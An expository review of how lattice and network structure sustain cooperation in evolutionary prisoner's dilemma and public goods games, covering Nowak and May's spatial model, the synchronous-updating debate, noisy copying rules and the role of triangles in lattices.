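# How network and spatial structure can sustain cooperation in prisoner's dilemma and public goods games

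## The two games and how they are played on a network

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play games with one another and in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Biologists apply it to inherited behaviour, where payoffs represent offspring, and social scientists apply it to learned behaviour, where people copy those who do well. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation, which is behaviour that lowers the actor's own payoff and benefits somebody else. Selection removes such behaviour in the simplest models, yet cells, animals and people cooperate all the time.

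Network reciprocity, also called spatial reciprocity, is one proposed explanation for cooperation. If each member of a population interacts with a few fixed neighbours and copies only them, cooperators can end up beside other cooperators and benefit from one another's help. Interest grew quickly after 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May published simulations of cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Most work since then uses two games, the prisoner's dilemma for pairs and the public goods game for groups.

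### The prisoner's dilemma and two simpler versions of it

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, a review of how time and space alter such games, use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player earns more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

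| What the player and the partner do | General | Example | Weak version | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player defects, partner cooperates | T | 5 | T | b |
| Both cooperate | R | 3 | 1 | b − c |
| Both defect | P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | S | 0 | 0 | −c |

To simplify their simulations, Nowak and May varied only one of the four payoffs. In their weak prisoner's dilemma, only T can change, and it is always above 1. (Many papers call it b, which can be confused with the b of the donation game.) This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because both choices earn 0 against a defector. In their review for physicists, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth point out that Nowak and May saw the same kind of behaviour on a grid when a cooperator lost a little to each defector. The simplification seems harmless as long as that loss is small.

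In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b, with b > c. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting saves exactly c whatever the partner does, which simplifies the algebra. Mathematical papers usually use this game, including *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006).

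The weak game is more favorable to cooperators than a donation game with the same temptation. If a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, the temptation becomes 1.5 and a cooperator who meets a defector gets −0.5. In the weak game with T = 1.5, that cooperator gets 0. A threshold for T therefore cannot be converted into a threshold for b/c by algebra alone.

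### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each of G players chooses whether to contribute 1 to a pool. The pool is multiplied by r and split equally among all G players, including those who contributed nothing. If n players contribute, everyone receives rn/G, so each contributor ends up with 1 less than each non-contributor.

In a public goods game with G = 5 players and a multiplication factor of r = 3, each player nets 3 − 1 = 2 if all five contribute 1. If one withholds, the pool of 4 grows to 12 and everyone receives 2.4, so the withholder nets 2.4 and the other four net 1.4. If nobody contributes, nobody gets anything. A contribution of 1 returns only r/G, here 0.6, to the contributor, so a player does better by withholding whenever r is below G, although the group as a whole gains from contributions whenever r is above 1. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review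 of group interactions, gives r = G as the critical condition for a well-mixed population. Some researchers use r/G instead, which puts the threshold at 1.

In a single group, the linear public goods game is equivalent to a set of two-player donation games. A contributor gives r/G to each of the G − 1 others at a net cost to itself of 1 − r/G, so each donation game has b = r/G and c = (1 − r/G)/(G − 1). In the example, b is 0.6 and c is 0.1, and the lone withholder collects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, as before. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, discuss a group of three microbes that may release a useful chemical and claim that pairwise games cannot generate the payoffs, which is too strong for the linear game in a single group. On a network, however, playing in groups changes who affects whom. Two players with no direct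 tie can still be in the same group, and Perc and colleagues attribute the distinctive behaviour of group games on lattices to these extra connections.

### Why cooperators vanish in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other. Let x be the fraction of cooperators. In the donation game, a partner cooperates with probability x, so a defector earns bx per game on average and a cooperator earns bx − c, which is c less at every x. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector earns 2.7 and a cooperator 1.7 when x is 0.9, and they earn 0.3 and −0.7 when x is 0.1.

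Defectors also earn more than cooperators in the other games. In the general prisoner's dilemma, the difference is x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S), and both brackets are positive. In the weak version it is (T − 1)x, which is positive as long as any cooperators remain. In the public goods game it is 1 − r/G.

Copying does the rest. The standard description is the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors).

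The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often a cooperator and a defector meet. The last bracket is always negative, so x falls towards zero from any starting point below 1. In the donation game the population's average payoff, (b − c)x, falls with it. Szabó and Fáth get the same outcome when players copy noisily, sometimes adopting the strategy of someone worse off. The noise and the number of partners affect only the speed of the decline.

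The argument depends on cooperators and defectors facing the same mix of partners. Suppose instead that a cooperator's partners cooperate with frequency x₁ and a defector's with frequency x₂. Cooperators then earn more whenever b(x₁ − x₂) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference must exceed one third. Copying among neighbours produces such a difference even if players do not recognise one another, because a player who copies a neighbouring cooperator becomes a cooperator with a cooperating neighbour.

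Players must also keep the same few partners from round to round. Szabó and Fáth note that a large population in which each player draws a handful of new partners at random every round behaves like one in which everybody meets everybody.

### Networks

A network (or graph) is a set of players and the links between them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree k is the number of neighbours it has. A well-mixed population is a complete network, in which all players are neighbours.

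A lattice is a regular grid. On the square lattice each player usually has either the four nearest neighbours (k = 4) or, with the diagonals, eight (k = 8). Researchers generally join opposite edges of the grid so that no player is on a border. The clustering coefficient is the share of a player's pairs of neighbours who are themselves neighbours. It is zero on the square lattice with k = 4, 2/5 on the triangular lattice, where k = 6, and 3/7 on the square lattice with diagonals. In a random regular network every player has the same number of neighbours, but the links are placed at random, so a large network has almost no triangles. Roca and colleagues use such networks as a control, to separate the effect of having few neighbours from the effect of spatial layout.

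### One round of the standard model

Every player is either a cooperator or a defector. In each round, a player plays the game with all its neighbours, using the same strategy against each, and adds up the payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator with k neighbours, i of them cooperators, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. In the public goods game, a group usually consists of a player and its k neighbours, so the group size is G = k + 1, and each player takes part in G overlapping groups. Players may then update their strategies.

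The following example illustrates how much depends on the update rule. In a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.3 on a square lattice with k = 4, a defector has cooperators to its north and east and defectors to its south and west, so it earns 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. The north neighbour has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, the east neighbour has two and earns 2, the west neighbour, a defector, has one and earns 1.3, and the south neighbour has none and earns 0.

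Under Nowak and May's copy-the-best rule, a player adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most among itself and its neighbours. North's payoff of 3 is higher than the defector's 2.6, so the defector is certain to become a cooperator.

Pairwise comparison works differently. The player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(payoff of neighbour − own payoff)/K]).

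Physicists call this the Fermi formula, where K is the noise, the counterpart of temperature. When K = 0.4, the defector copies north with probability 0.73 if it picks north, and copies east with probability 0.18 if it picks east, even though east earns less than the defector does. When K = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.002. As K grows, both approach one half and payoffs matter less and less.

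Under a third rule, a player copies a neighbor with probability proportional to the payoff gain, and never copies one who earns less. Dividing the gain by a constant keeps the probability below 1. Roca and colleagues use a constant that here equals 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, so the defector copies north with probability 0.4/5.2, about 0.08, and never copies east. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so they treat it as the right rule for isolating the effect of structure.

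The remaining rule, death-birth replacement, comes from biology. A player chosen at random dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with their offspring, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The dead player's own payoff has no effect. Ohtsuki and colleagues set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. If our defector dies and w = 1, the cooperating neighbours hold 5 of the 6.3 units of fitness and win the site with probability 0.79. If w = 0.01, the probability is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 they would have if payoffs didn't matter, since they are two of the four neighbours. This is close to weak selection, the limit in which payoffs barely affect who is copied, and most exact results assume it. Roca and colleagues also use the name death-birth for a variant in which the old occupant competes too. Ohtsuki and colleagues call that variant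 imitation updating, and it has a different threshold.

These probabilities show why results differ between papers. According to Roca and colleagues, the choice of rule generally does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population but becomes crucial once the population has structure. The probabilities do not rank the rules by how much cooperation they produce, because each rule also determines how often cooperators become defectors.

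Modelers can also choose whether players update all at once or one at a time in random order. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can give spurious results when noise is very low. Roca and colleagues found in a large set of simulations that the timing seldom made a difference.

### Two meanings of success

Researchers who report that a network "promotes cooperation" may mean either of two things.

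In one sense, cooperation is sustained if cooperators persist. To test this, researchers scatter cooperators and defectors at random, usually half and half, run the model for a long time and measure the fraction x of players who still cooperate. Cooperators have survived if x stays above zero. Roca and colleagues ran 10,000 players for 10,000 steps, averaged x over the last 1,000 and repeated this 100 times. In principle, one strategy eventually dies out in any finite population and cannot return by copying, but the time this takes grows very rapidly with population size. Perc and colleagues therefore recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side, especially near the point where cooperators disappear.

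The second is a fixation probability above 1/N. This is the probability that a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, spreads its strategy to the entire population. If payoffs had no influence, it would be 1/N, so selection favours cooperation when it is higher. In a population of 100 the neutral probability is 1%, so a network that raises it to 1.2% meets this criterion, although cooperation still dies out in 98.8% of attempts.

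Cooperation can persist in a model where a single cooperator has no chance of taking over. Under copy-the-best in the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, a lone cooperator earns 0 while the defectors next to it earn T, so it switches to defection at the first update and its fixation probability is zero. If half the players on the same lattice start as cooperators, some of them will by chance form clusters, which can last indefinitely.

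Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.7, death-birth replacement) on a lattice of 100 by 100 players at two strengths of selection. At 0.01, the population drifted almost as if payoffs had no effect and soon became uniform. At 0.1, it settled into a fluctuating mixture of both strategies. Exact theory covers weak selection, but under strong selection it is feasible only on special networks such as stars. The condition b/c > k, which concerns fixation under weak selection, therefore does not predict what fraction of players will cooperate in a simulation with strong selection.

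### Why this is not direct reciprocity

The word "reciprocity" is slightly misleading because players in these models don't reciprocate. Direct reciprocity is cooperation between two players who meet repeatedly and respond to what the other did. In its best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity works only if the players are likely enough to meet again, which in the donation game means with a probability above c/b, or one third when b = 3 and c = 1.

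Network reciprocity, unlike direct reciprocity, requires no memory of past play, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve repeated meetings with the same partners. In the models, a cooperator helps every neighbour in every round, whatever that neighbour did before, and a defector helps none. A player's behaviour changes only when it adopts a neighbour's strategy. Under death-birth replacement even that requires no decision, since an offspring inherits its parent's strategy. The mechanism can therefore operate among bacteria as well as people. It is harder to study in people, because subjects who play several rounds with the same neighbours do remember, and can answer defection with defection.

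## How clusters of cooperators survive on a lattice

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, players occupy the cells of a square lattice. In each round, every player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its eight nearest neighbours and once with itself, and adds up the nine payoffs. All players then update simultaneously by the copy-the-best rule. The rules involve no randomness, so the starting arrangement and the value of T determine everything that follows.

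Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of a textbook on simulating such games, quote Killingback and Doebeli's justification for letting a cell play against itself, which is that the cell may hold a whole population of individuals with the same strategy, who also meet one another. Self-play favours cooperation, because a cooperator gains a point from itself and a defector gains nothing.

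### The arithmetic of a border

Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator on the border plays five other cooperators and itself, so it earns 6. The defector facing it plays three cooperators and earns 3T. A cooperator one column further in is surrounded by cooperators and earns 9.

A defector on the border earns 3T, while the cooperators next to it earn 6. If T is below 2, the cooperators earn more, so the defector becomes a cooperator. A cooperator on the border has defecting neighbors that earn 3T, but the cooperators behind it earn 9, so it does not change. All the defectors along the border convert at once, so the border moves one column to the right and stays straight, and the same thing happens in the next round.

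In a square block of defectors, those at the corners do better than those along the sides. A corner defector touches five cooperators and earns 5T. The cooperators next to it compare this with the 9 earned by the cooperators behind them, and defect if T is above 9/5. With T = 1.9, a corner defector earns 9.5, so the block grows at its corners. A defector on the side earns 5.7, less than the 6 earned by the cooperator next to it, so the block shrinks along its sides.

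Cooperators can also spread from a small block. A lone cooperator disappears in the next round, even though it earns a point from itself. In a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator earns 4, while a defector outside touches at most two cooperators and so earns at most 2T. If T is below 2, the block grows to 4 × 4 and keeps growing as long as only defectors surround it.

Growing clusters eventually run into one another. When only a one-cell-wide line of defectors separates two blocks of cooperators, each defector in the line touches six cooperators and earns 6T, which is 11.4 when T = 1.9. Every cooperator beside the line then defects. When T is between 9/5 and 2, clusters of cooperators therefore grow, collide, break up and grow again from the fragments.

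Without self-play the same reasoning gives different numbers, and the range of T in which both sides can advance becomes much narrower:

| | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a cluster earns | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight border earns | 6 | 5 |
| Defector facing a straight border earns | 3T | 3T |
| Defector on the corner of a square block earns | 5T | 5T |
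| Cooperators advance along straight borders if | T < 2 | T < 5/3 |
| Defectors advance at corners if | T > 9/5 | T > 8/5 |
| Long-run x when both advance | about 0.318 | about 0.30 |

The values without self-play agree with those of Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of his book *Evolutionary Dynamics*.

### The shifting patterns and the number 0.318

When T is between 9/5 and 2, the pattern of cooperators and defectors on a large lattice keeps changing, but the fraction of cooperators stays nearly constant. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999), a survey of the field's early years, gives the average fraction as 0.3178 and shows that simulations reach it from both a random mixture and a single defector among cooperators.

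This number equals 12 ln 2 − 8 to four decimals, and the literature sometimes gives it in that form. The evidence that different starting arrangements lead to this value is numerical, although the formula makes it look like a proven result. Nowak and Sigmund claim this convergence for many starting arrangements, but not all. For example, a lattice full of defectors stays that way.

The most striking patterns start from a single defector in the middle of a lattice of cooperators. Defection spreads to a 3 × 3 block, then a 5 × 5 block, and then a pattern like a Persian carpet, with clusters of cooperators moving about inside. The pattern always keeps its fourfold symmetry because the rules treat all directions alike and all players update at the same time. On a finite lattice, it must eventually repeat because there are finitely many possible arrangements, but this can take an extremely long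 time.

At lower values of T, cooperators outnumber defectors. Cooperators' scores are whole numbers and defectors' scores are multiples of T, so the dynamics change only where two scores tie, at fractions such as 4/3 or 8/5. Nowak ran the version without self-play at several values between these points. At T = 1.10, thin lines of defectors cross a mostly cooperative lattice and hardly change. At 1.35, the lines join into a network that pulses between one and three cells in width. A one-cell line widens because each defector in it earns 6T = 8.1, just above the 8 of an interior cooperator. A three-cell line narrows because a defector on its edge earns only 3T = 4.05 and loses to a border cooperator's 5. At 1.65, the lattice is in the shifting regime, and at 1.70 defectors hold most of it, with a few cooperative clusters that neither grow nor shrink.

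Other lattices give similar results. With four neighbours and no self-play, the shifting regime lies between 4/3 and 3/2. On a hexagonal lattice, where each player has six neighbours, Nowak found coexistence, but only in more static patterns.

### Huberman and Glance's objection

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center challenged the assumption that everybody updates at once. They argued that in most social settings people act at different and unrelated times. A simulation that updates everyone simultaneously may produce patterns that don't occur in the real world.

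They tested this on a 99 × 99 lattice with fixed boundaries, using the same payoffs as Nowak and May, including self-play. One defector started in the centre and everyone else cooperated. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetric patterns at generation 217. They then ran the same start with time steps so short that at most one player updated in each, copying the current highest scorer in its neighbourhood. The average number of updates per generation stayed the same. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting.

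Huberman and Glance wrote that this always happens if there is at least one defector at the start. They did not state their value of T, but the pattern they reproduced occurs when T is between 9/5 and 2. The claim cannot be true for every T. In their set-up, a lone defector earns 8T, which is less than the 9 earned by a cooperator two cells away if T is below 9/8. Every neighbour of the defector has such a cooperator among its own neighbours, so none of them copies the defector, whatever the order of updating.

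Later accounts have also made the objection sound broader than it was. Nowak and Sigmund say it concluded that spatial games offer little hope of explaining cooperation in biological communities. In their 1993 paper, Huberman and Glance questioned the conclusions about territory and a universal long-run average, and called for asynchronous simulations unless someone shows that a common clock exists. They accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction. They also found that cooperation could survive without a common clock if players acted on out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation.

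The order of updating matters so much at high T because it changes the shape of the border, and so the payoffs along it. At T = 1.9, a straight border stays straight if all the defectors along it convert together. If only one converts, the defector beside it now touches four cooperators and earns 7.6. That defector's highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7, so it does not convert. The new cooperator also neighbours the defector earning 7.6, and it returns to defecting if its turn comes again before anything else changes. Longer stretches of the border do sometimes advance, but a single defector left behind in a notch touches five cooperators and earns 9.5, more than any cooperator can. Nowak makes the general point that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

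### The reply and the second exchange

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994, in the journal that had published the objection. They had looked at the whole range of T from 1 to 2, and they had also relaxed a different assumption, that the best score always wins. Nowak and Sigmund describe the rule. If A is a player's score, a cooperator takes over a site with probability

(sum of Aᵐ over cooperators in the neighbourhood) / (sum of Aᵐ over everyone in the neighbourhood).

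The exponent m sets how strongly scores affect who is copied. If m = 0 they have no effect, if m = 1 each player's chance of being copied is proportional to its score, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes copy-the-best. With T = 1.9, a defector on a straight border has three cooperators earning 6 in its neighbourhood and three defectors, itself included, earning 5.7, while the remaining defectors earn nothing. It is certain to become a cooperator under copy-the-best, but the probability falls to 0.63 with m = 10 and to 0.51 with m = 1, where a small lead in score has almost no effect.

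Nowak and his co-authors confirmed Huberman and Glance's finding that, with copy-the-best and T close to 2, cooperators survive only if everyone updates at once. But large regions of T and m sustained cooperation under both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. With proportional winning (m = 1), cooperators survived at more values of T when players updated one at a time. This is good evidence that spatial cooperation does not generally require simultaneous updating. It is weaker evidence for spatial cooperation itself, because under proportional winning, arguably the more natural rule for biology, cooperators survived over only a small range of T with either kind of updating.

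*More Spatial Games* (Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May, 1994), the longer companion to the reply, compared regular with random arrays. In the random arrays described in Nowak's later chapter, players lie at random points on a plane, and two players are neighbours if they are closer than some fixed distance. Cooperators survive if that distance is not too large, but their long-run share depends on the starting arrangement, and Nowak and his colleagues had found no game that produces the chaotic regime on such an array. Empty cells help cooperators considerably. If a cell may stay vacant when the players around it score badly, cells near defectors become empty and cooperators move into them, even with m = 1 and very large T.

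*More Spatial Games* also shows that a strategy can have the higher average payoff and still die out, because only the players at the border affect who copies whom. Suppose a 3 × 3 block of cooperators is surrounded by a great many defectors, with T = 2.7 and no self-play. The cooperators average 4.4 points, while the defectors average close to zero because most of them never meet a cooperator. But a defector facing the middle of a side earns 8.1, more than the 8 earned by the cooperator at the centre. All eight outer cooperators therefore switch to defection, and the one at the centre switches in the next round.

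The debate resumed in *Nature* in 1996, when Mukherji and colleagues argued that the 1992 result was fragile. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, Mukherji's group showed that cooperation collapses in the shifting regime if only about 15% of players fail to synchronise. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996). According to Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Nowak's group argued across its replies that cooperation persists under asynchronous updating at other values of T, and that discrete time suits the many organisms that first interact and then reproduce.

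### How much of the result survives

Saif and Gade tested intermediate degrees of synchrony by letting each player update with probability p in each round. They kept self-play and set T = 1.83. On a lattice of 60 × 60 players, cooperators lasted only if p was at least about 0.9, roughly in line with Mukherji and colleagues' 15%. At this threshold, the long-run share of cooperators jumped from zero to a substantial value. Just below it, cooperators could persist for a very long time before suddenly vanishing, so they would have wrongly appeared to survive in a short simulation. When T was outside the range from 1.8 to 2, p did not determine whether cooperators survived. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), a survey, reports that Grilo and Correia also found sharp changes in cooperation as they varied the degree of synchrony smoothly.

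Cooperation in this range depends on more than the order of updating. Izquierdo and colleagues started from T = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 lattice, where the fraction of cooperators, x, is about 0.32, and changed one assumption at a time. Cooperation collapsed when players updated one by one, when they no longer played against themselves, when 5% of updates were random, and when two defectors got 0.1 each instead of nothing.

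The arithmetic explains two of these failures. Without self-play, cooperators advance along straight borders only if T is below 5/3, and 1.85 is well above that. If mutual defection pays 0.1, a border defector collects 0.6 from its five defecting neighbours and itself, which raises its score from 5.55 to 6.15, above the cooperator's 6. The range of T in which both sides advance then moves to 1.72–1.8. So the weak prisoner's dilemma is a harmless simplification only if T is not close to one of these thresholds.

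When the same authors made all four changes at once, with T = 1.3 and 25% cooperators at the start, more than half of the players still cooperated in the long run. Nowak also shows a 3 × 3 block of cooperators spreading among defectors at T = 1.59, with one-at-a-time updating and no self-play.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) made the broadest comparison in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. They simulated 1,681 games among players with eight neighbours and no self-play, varying both T and the payoff S that a cooperator gets from a defector, under several copying rules and with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Under copy-the-best, the order of updating made an important difference only in games with T above 5/3 and S between 0 and about 0.3, and they place Huberman and Glance's game in this region. Of the rules they tried, only copy-the-best helped cooperators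 much in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a more serious reservation about the 1992 result than the dispute over the order of updating.

*The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (Duffy and Janssen, 2016) proves that clusters of cooperators can survive on a lattice with four neighbours and no self-play when T is between 1 and 4/3. In each round, the players who would do better to copy a neighbour take turns in random order, and the scores change after every turn. After the first round, no defector has four cooperating neighbours, so no defector earns more than 3T, which is less than 4. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4, so neither it nor any of its neighbours can see a higher score, and all five keep cooperating permanently, whatever the order of turns.

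A cluster of defectors among cooperators therefore cannot spread far. If it fits in a square of side ℓ, it never leaves the surrounding square of side ℓ + 4, and a single defector becomes a pair and spreads no further. Among defectors, one or two cooperators always die out. Three in a line always become a stable cross of five, and three in an L-shape do so half the time and otherwise vanish. The random starting arrangement determines how many such clusters there are, so the final share of cooperators depends on the initial share, unlike the 0.318 of the synchronous model.

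## How noise, geometry and the copying rule move the threshold

Copy-the-best is deterministic. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) instead uses the noisy Fermi formula. Each player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and itself, and players update one at a time in random order.

With noise, the population has three possible outcomes, depending on T. If T is only slightly above 1, everybody ends up cooperating. In a middle range, cooperators and defectors coexist, and the share of cooperators falls as T rises. Above an upper threshold, everybody defects. At K = 0.5, coexistence begins at T = 1.2687 and ends at 1.6644. At K = 0.1, cooperators last until T = 1.8472. The long-run share of cooperators no longer depends on the starting arrangement. At low noise, the share still drops in steps near T = 4/3 and 3/2, as in the deterministic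 model, but these steps smooth out as K grows.

Defectors can disappear completely from a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, even though a lone defector earns more than its neighbours. It earns 4T, while each cooperator beside it earns 4 (from three neighbours and itself), so one of them soon copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 points earned by the cooperators around them, and one of the pair soon goes back to cooperating. If that is the original defector, defection has moved by one cell. Small groups of defectors therefore wander around the lattice. They merge when they meet, and occasionally one splits or dies out by chance. Defectors disappear when groups merge and die out faster than they split.

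This regime depends on self-play, in which each cooperator also earns a point from itself. Without self-play, Szabó and Fáth give thresholds of T = 0.952 and T = 1.0728 at K = 0.4. The lower threshold is below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so some defectors always survive when T is above 1. The upper threshold is far below the 1.6644 that Szabó and Tőke found with self-play at similar noise, so most of the range of T that allowed cooperation in their model came from self-play.

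### How cooperators die out

Just below the upper threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift and change shape, much as groups of defectors do near the lower threshold. A colony can die out, split in two, or merge with another, and merging improves its chance of survival.

The process resembles an epidemic. In a standard model of epidemics, the contact process, infected sites pass the infection to their neighbours at some rate and recover at another, and the infection cannot come back once the last site has recovered. Here cooperation is the infection, since a player can acquire it only from a cooperating neighbour. Physicists put all such processes in one family, the directed percolation class, named after a model of liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction. Members of the family differ in their details but die out along the same curve.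 Close to the threshold T_c,

x ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.58 on a two-dimensional lattice.

Szabó and Tőke's simulations gave β = 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. At the lower threshold, where the defectors die out, they found β = 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5. The curve did not appear there at K = 0.1, which they attributed to the wandering and splitting of gangs changing too abruptly with T.

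Because the exponent is below 1, the decline gets steeper as T approaches the threshold. Moving from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.0001 below it cuts the share of cooperators by a factor of about 14. Random swings in the share also become larger and last longer, and Szabó and Fáth warned that measuring a share near 1% accurately could take a personal computer several weeks. The universality class fixes the shape of the curve but not the position of the threshold, which still depends on the noise and the lattice. The curve has this shape only if copying involves some chance. Under copy-the-best, as Roca and colleagues note, cooperation disappears in a sudden jump.

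### Why some noise helps on the square lattice

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, dropped self-play and, for many values of K, measured the highest T at which cooperators survive. Plotting this threshold against K gives a phase diagram, in which cooperators survive everywhere below the curve. Every player had four neighbours on each lattice plotted, so the lattices differed only in how the links were arranged.

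On the square lattice the threshold is 1 at zero noise, rises to a peak near a noise level of K = 0.32, and falls back towards 1 as the noise grows without limit. The peak is low, and at K = 0.4 the threshold is only 1.0728. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperators at T = 1.03 survive if K is between 0.084 and 1.151 and die out outside that range.

Cooperators die out at high noise because payoffs then hardly affect who copies whom. Their extinction at zero noise is more surprising. A possible reason lies in the payoffs where a thin line of defectors runs into a block of cooperators, for example at T = 1.03.

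- The defector at the tip of the line touches three cooperators and earns 3.09. The cooperator ahead of it earns 3.
- A defector in the middle of the line touches two cooperators and earns 2.06. The cooperators beside it earn 3.

Without noise, the defectors' tiny payoff lead at the tip is as decisive as the cooperators' large lead in the middle, so the line of defectors keeps getting longer. Defectors in the middle do become cooperators, but each then earns only 2 and sits between two defectors who now earn 3.09, so it can easily switch back. With K = 0.32, the cooperator ahead of the tip copies the defector there with probability only 0.57 if it picks that defector, while a defector in the middle copies a cooperator beside it with probability 0.95. Moderate noise almost cancels the defectors' small advantages and leaves the cooperators' large ones nearly intact. At K = 3 the two probabilities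 are 0.51 and 0.58, and the cooperators' advantage has mostly gone too.

Randomness in the payoffs can have a similar effect. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations in which Matjaž Perc kept K very low and added random fluctuations to the payoffs instead. The share of cooperators again peaked at an intermediate level of randomness.

### Triangles that touch

The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles and so has four neighbours, as on the square lattice, but the phase diagram is quite different. The threshold is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily as the noise K rises.

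Szabó and Fáth explain this by following one triangle of cooperators in a population of defectors, with almost no noise. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. Each defector next to the triangle touches one of them and earns T, so sooner or later one of these defectors copies its cooperating neighbour. The new cooperator earns only 1, so it may defect again. It shares a second triangle with the cooperator it copied and one other defector. That defector now touches two cooperators and earns 2T, while the cooperator at the shared corner has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. If T is below 3/2, 3 is more than 2T, and the defector may well convert before the new cooperator turns back. The second triangle is then complete, and each of its members earns at least 2.

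If the new cooperator does revert to defection first, the original triangle remains, and cooperation can spread from it again. Cooperation can therefore spread from triangle to triangle but rarely retreats. Defectors also survive because the spread stops where two branches of cooperating triangles approach the same defector, who then collects payoffs from both.

A high clustering coefficient does not by itself help cooperation. Szabó and colleagues showed this with a lattice made up of groups of four players, in which each player is linked to the other three in the group and to one player in another group. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, against 1/3 for the Kagome lattice, yet its phase diagram is almost identical to that of the square lattice, where the coefficient is zero.

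The single links between groups make it hard for cooperation to spread. Suppose one group cooperates and the groups around it defect. A defector linked to the cooperating group may copy its cooperating neighbour, but it then earns 1, while the three other members of its own group each earn T from it. At low noise none of them copies it, and it soon copies one of them. Szabó and colleagues add that each group is a small well-mixed population, since all its members meet each other, and defectors do better in such a population.

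Szabó and colleagues conjectured that, when there is almost no noise, cooperation survives only on lattices where overlapping triangles form a connected path across the whole system. In their simulations, cooperators survived on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, but died out on the square lattice with four neighbours, the cubic lattice and the honeycomb lattice. A random network built from triangles that share corners also sustained cooperation, so the structure need not be flat or look regular. The conjecture rests on simulations of one copying rule, and they found one exception, a one-dimensional lattice.

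Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, found similar differences in a public goods game in which each player counts only the earnings from the group centred on itself. Players cooperated more on the Kagome lattice than on the square lattice, although both give each player four neighbours. When the noise was almost zero and r was below the group size, cooperators disappeared from the square lattice but persisted on the Kagome and triangular lattices. A few also persisted on the honeycomb lattice, which has no triangles, because clusters left over from the random start could neither grow nor shrink.

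Triangles lose their importance as the noise K increases. Among the networks with four neighbours per node that Szabó and Fáth compare, cooperation at high K does best on random regular networks, which contain almost no short loops.

### Chains and larger neighbourhoods

Players on a one-dimensional chain, with one neighbour on each side, cannot sustain cooperation. Strategies change only where a cooperator stands next to a defector. That cooperator has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 1, while the defector has at least one and earns at least T. The cooperator always earns less, so every cluster of cooperators tends to shrink from both ends under any rule that makes players more likely to copy those who earn more. This argument does not apply to the square lattice, where a cooperator on a border can have three cooperating neighbours.

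If each player on the chain also plays with its second-nearest neighbours, the argument no longer holds. At the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, the last cooperator earns 2 and the first defector earns 2T. But the defector also neighbours the second-last cooperator, who earns 3, and copying that player is an improvement if T is below 3/2. In preliminary simulations, Szabó and Fáth found that at higher noise the population switched directly from full cooperation to full defection at a single T above 1. Below a certain noise level, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range of T. The upper limit of that range fell to 1 as the noise vanished, which makes this chain the exception to the conjecture, since it is full of overlapping triangles.

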